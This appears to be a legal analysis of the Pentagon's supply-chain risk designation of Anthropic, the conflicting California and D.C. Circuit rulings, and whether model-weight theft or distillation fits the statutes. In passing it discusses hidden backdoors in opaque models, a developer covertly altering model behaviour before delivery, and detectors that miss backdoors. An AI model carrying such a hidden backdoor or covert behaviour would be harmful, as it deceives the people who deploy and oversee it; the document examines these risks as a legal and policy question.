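Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer attached his memorandum to a joint recommendation that found that using Anthropic posed a "supply chain risk". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no other analysis behind the section 3252 designation. Michael added to his reasons in declarations of 17 and 24 March, after Anthropic had sued.

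His broadest point was that nobody can fully inspect a language model. The Pentagon, he wrote, "would be forced to operate a black box controlled by a hostile party", and the box might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Claude is a black box, but so is every other frontier model, and the government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other opaque models. His argument therefore depends on whether Anthropic is a hostile party.

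Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that a deployed copy is fixed and that the company cannot access it. A fixed model can still become outdated as the world changes, but this is also true of competitors' models.

A more alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In his first declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second, a week later, he omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern. Judge Lin counted the change against the government, reasoning that if officials had believed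 in such an obvious danger, it would presumably have been central to the designation.

Michael's complaint about an operational veto had more substance. He wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander has good reason not to want to need a supplier's permission during a battle. However, this was an open demand in a negotiation, and the Pentagon could protect itself by refusing and buying from someone else. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

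The Pentagon also objected that, in a conversation with a Pentagon software supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The official record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

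These complaints all reflected a loss of trust. Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had "escalated" during the contract talks from potentially manageable to an unacceptable threat. He blamed the company's terms, its supposed approval role, its questions about the operation, and its behaviour "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". None of these was a change in the technology or in how well Anthropic protected it. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the two limits were in force, and had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before 27 February.

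The Pentagon has also cited Anthropic's foreign employees. Of its arguments, this one relates most closely to theft, because a foreign government might recruit an employee to copy or sabotage a model. But it applies to every leading American developer, and Judge Lin does not mention it among the grounds the government defended before her.

### Why theft is missing from the Pentagon's reasons

Judge Lin quotes Michael's memorandum at length and reviews the joint recommendation, both declarations and the government's briefs. Her account of these documents does not mention theft of weights or trade secrets, or unauthorised distillation. Michael comes closest when he writes that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation". In principle that could include manipulation by a foreign spy, but in her account he is describing interference by Anthropic itself.

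Officials could have cited two events as signs that Anthropic struggles to protect its technology from theft. Anthropic had reported the copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax a week before Michael finished his memorandum. In May 2025, it had publicly narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered employees recruited by a foreign state.

Secret evidence does not explain the omission either, at least in the California case. Judge Lin noted that the government had filed its entire administrative record, the documents that justify an official decision, on the court's public docket. American agencies may hold classified intelligence about thefts from Anthropic, but the Pentagon did not cite any as a basis for the section 3252 designation.

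In his second declaration, Michael mentioned a Pentagon audit for "malicious or unintended software intrusions" into the Anthropic technology the department already had. The government did not claim that the audit had found evidence of wrongdoing. According to Judge Lin, a report that an outside company prepared on 26 February as part of a background check also contained no evidence for the risks in Michael's memorandum.

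Michael, who was in the middle of a contract dispute with Anthropic, wrote the assessment. The Pentagon's intelligence chief was the official best placed to judge a threat from foreign spies, and might have dealt with espionage more directly. Congress had dropped the intelligence chief's assessment from section 3252 in December 2024, but the Pentagon's own regulations still required it. Michael said his office had taken over supply-chain assessments for AI after several reorganisations. Judge Lin held that this broke the regulations, since nobody had amended them and Michael had not claimed that the intelligence chief was unavailable.

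Other parts of the government did not act as if Anthropic were dangerously insecure. In April, the company offered agencies access to Mythos, then its strongest model, and according to news reports, the NSA had begun to deploy it.

### The government's strongest case, and the reply

Hegseth reaffirmed the designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). By that summer, the government was defending its position in California on much narrower grounds than in March. It now relied on what Anthropic could do to a model before delivery and on the loss of trust, and no longer on the risk of Anthropic accessing a running model.

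This version of the argument deserves serious consideration. A developer decides during training what its model will do and what it will refuse, and the military cannot read those intentions in the finished weights it receives. Its tests may miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so it has to rely partly on the developer's honesty. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy judgements. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that giving up the two limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Both statutes let officials act on a risk, without waiting for proof of sabotage that might come only when the model failed in combat.

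The government also argued that ending its own contracts would not solve the problem. Other defence contractors build Claude into their products, so Anthropic could still reach military systems as a subcontractor.

The first reply is that almost any supplier could do the same. Judge Lin observed that many companies selling information technology to the military could hide unwanted functions in an update if they wished. OpenAI and Google also train their models where the Pentagon can't observe them. If the Pentagon could exclude a company just because its model is opaque and the company has access to it before delivery, it could exclude all of them. Anthropic differed from the others in disagreeing publicly with the Pentagon, but that is weak evidence of a plan for secret sabotage, because a company that meant to corrupt a model would have done better to accept the terms quietly.

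Different contract terms would not have removed the danger either. The government's lawyers wrote that they feared hidden changes "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and Judge Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. The government could answer that signing would have preserved the trust it later lost, but it would not have made the weights easier to inspect. If refusing a clause is the main evidence that a supplier might commit sabotage, the Pentagon can in practice designate any company that turns down its terms.

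The Pentagon further weakened its case by continuing to negotiate with Anthropic, which officials would be unlikely to do if they believed the company would sabotage its own product. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

Judge Lin may have been too reassuring about testing. She relied on Anthropic's evidence that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The government could have cited experiments in which detectors missed backdoors to show that testing does not remove the need to trust the developer. But those experiments would not have shown that Anthropic deserved less trust than its competitors.

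### The California ruling

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on both constitutional and statutory grounds. She held that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's public statements about military AI, and that those statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them. It could not, because the President and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in the posts announcing the punishment. She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued, and with notice it could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models.

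Her reading of section 3252 is more relevant to theft. She held that its definition of supply-chain risk is aimed at covert acts or hacks, not at a company openly taking a position on contract terms. She cited a 2012 Pentagon instruction, written soon after Congress created the power, that described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She found that the government had shown no "articulable basis" to suspect Anthropic of planning such acts.

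Judge Lin also found procedural failures. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees but did not discuss any alternative in them. The government admitted procedural errors but called them harmless, and Lin disagreed.

Judge Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Its earlier appeal of her March preliminary order was already on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

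### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The judges heard argument in May. After Hegseth's decision of 3 June, Anthropic filed a second petition, and the court joined the two petitions.

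Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which opens by tying the Pentagon's decision to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual limits. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by the Pentagon itself or its contractors, presented a national-security risk covered by the statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court took the Pentagon's reasons largely from an under secretary's memorandum. The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. In its view, Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

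Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she argued Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake for "did not", since arguing that it did would have supported the majority.

The two outcomes differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 requires a risk from an "adversary", and Judge Lin did not accept that a supplier becomes one by being stubborn. Section 4713 covers "any person", and adds the broad verb "manipulate" to a list that begins with sabotage. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that Congress had designed section 4713 to stop "intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors", but the majority read it more broadly. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying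 on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The Senate committee's report on the original bill supports that criticism, because its examples were Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE. But Anthropic's brief also relied on the ordinary meaning of words, citing dictionary definitions of "sabotage", "malice" and "manipulation".

The courts also disagreed about notice. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could use section 4713's exception for urgent cases to exclude Anthropic immediately. Judge Lin, applying the constitutional guarantee of due process, saw no urgency because the Pentagon's fear was about future Claude models. The Pentagon decides when to install those, so it had time to hear from Anthropic first.

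The two courts disagree about free speech even though the same First Amendment applies in both, so the wording of the statutes cannot explain the difference. Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and had built the security case afterwards. The D.C. Circuit majority gave much more weight to the Pentagon's judgement about risk. Neither court has to follow the other, because Judge Lin's court is in California, which belongs to a different circuit.

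The two findings about Claude itself are compatible. If Claude is no riskier than other opaque models, and using it still presents a risk covered by section 4713, the Pentagon could probably make much the same case against any frontier developer it stopped trusting. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

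### The rehearing petition

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and cited the conflict with the California ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

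The court had not ruled on the petition as of 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. Unless the court changes the result, the section 4713 designation stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems despite Anthropic's victory in California.

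### Whether theft fits either definition

Neither case depended on whether theft from a developer creates a supply-chain risk. The analysis in the table below is therefore based on the statutory wording, and a court might interpret that wording differently.

| Event | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign spy alters a model before delivery | Fits, if the model is for a national security system | Fits |
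| A foreign spy copies weights to rehearse attacks on the military's model | Copying alone does not fit, but it may be evidence of a risk of subversion | Arguable |
| A rival copies weights to build a competing product | Does not fit | Weak case |
| An engineer takes designs to a start-up | Does not fit | Weak case |
| A company distils the model through the public service | Does not fit | Very weak case |

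Model theft is hard to fit under section 3252 because copying a file does not sabotage or subvert a system. The thief's identity can be a second obstacle. A foreign intelligence service is plainly an adversary, but a Chinese company copying Claude for profit is less obviously one unless the evidence ties it to the state.

A theft could still help to justify a section 3252 designation, as evidence that the intruder might also tamper with the next model. Judge Lin's main objection in Anthropic's case was that nobody had given a concrete reason to expect tampering, and evidence in the logs that an intruder had got into the training data would be such a reason.

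It is less clear whether she would apply the label to an honest developer that had been broken into. She wrote that the designation officially called Anthropic an adversary, which suggests that the supplier and the adversary are the same party. But the Pentagon was accusing Anthropic itself, so she did not have to decide whether the label covers an innocent supplier exploited by a third party. The wording itself does not rule out a designation then.

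Section 4713 gives the government a better argument because it covers a person who may "extract data". The older definition had no similar phrase, so the one Congress included in 2018 must add something. Data can be extracted without changing the original, and weights are data. On this reading, a spy extracts data from a covered product by copying weights from a cloud service that the Pentagon has bought.

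The rest of the sentence limits this argument. The word "otherwise" in "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" suggests that Congress thought of extraction as one kind of manipulation. The words "so as to" also seem to require a purpose such as spying or disruption. A rival that only wants to sell a cheaper chatbot has no such purpose, but a foreign service that wants the weights to find inputs that will mislead American analysts does. Copying the same file could therefore fall inside or outside the definition, depending on the thief's plans. A court could instead read "so as to" as referring to the result, but a commercial copy does not produce any of the listed results either.

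Whether the phrase about extracting data covers a theft of model weights also depends partly on where the weights are stolen from. A copy on the Pentagon's network or its cloud service is part of something the government uses. A developer's research computers may hold the same weights, but the government has not bought those computers, so the phrase covers a theft from them less clearly. A court might still treat the design of the military's model as the thing at risk.

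Distillation is the hardest to fit. If a model's answers counted as extracted data, every customer who saved a reply would be extracting data, and only the aim of harming a government system would distinguish offenders from other customers. Distilling Claude to practise attacks on the Pentagon's model might qualify, but there is no public evidence that any of the accused companies did this.

The D.C. Circuit's approach would probably make a theft-based designation easier to defend under section 4713. According to Anthropic's petition, the court ruled that the statute does not require hostility or a bad motive. If so, the Pentagon would not have to accuse the developer of disloyalty. It could argue that weak security exposes a military system to tampering by others, and ask the court to defer to that prediction. This would fit the statute more naturally than the case against Anthropic, provided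 the Pentagon had evidence linking the weakness to the product it receives.

The Pentagon would still have to show that excluding the supplier was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. After an intrusion, it could often just hold back the next model until investigators had checked that model. Exclusion would be easier to justify if the developer refused those checks or could not get the intruder out.

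A designation based on distillation also could not apply to Anthropic alone. In their advisory, the American agencies make the same accusation about models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the Pentagon would have to exclude those companies too.
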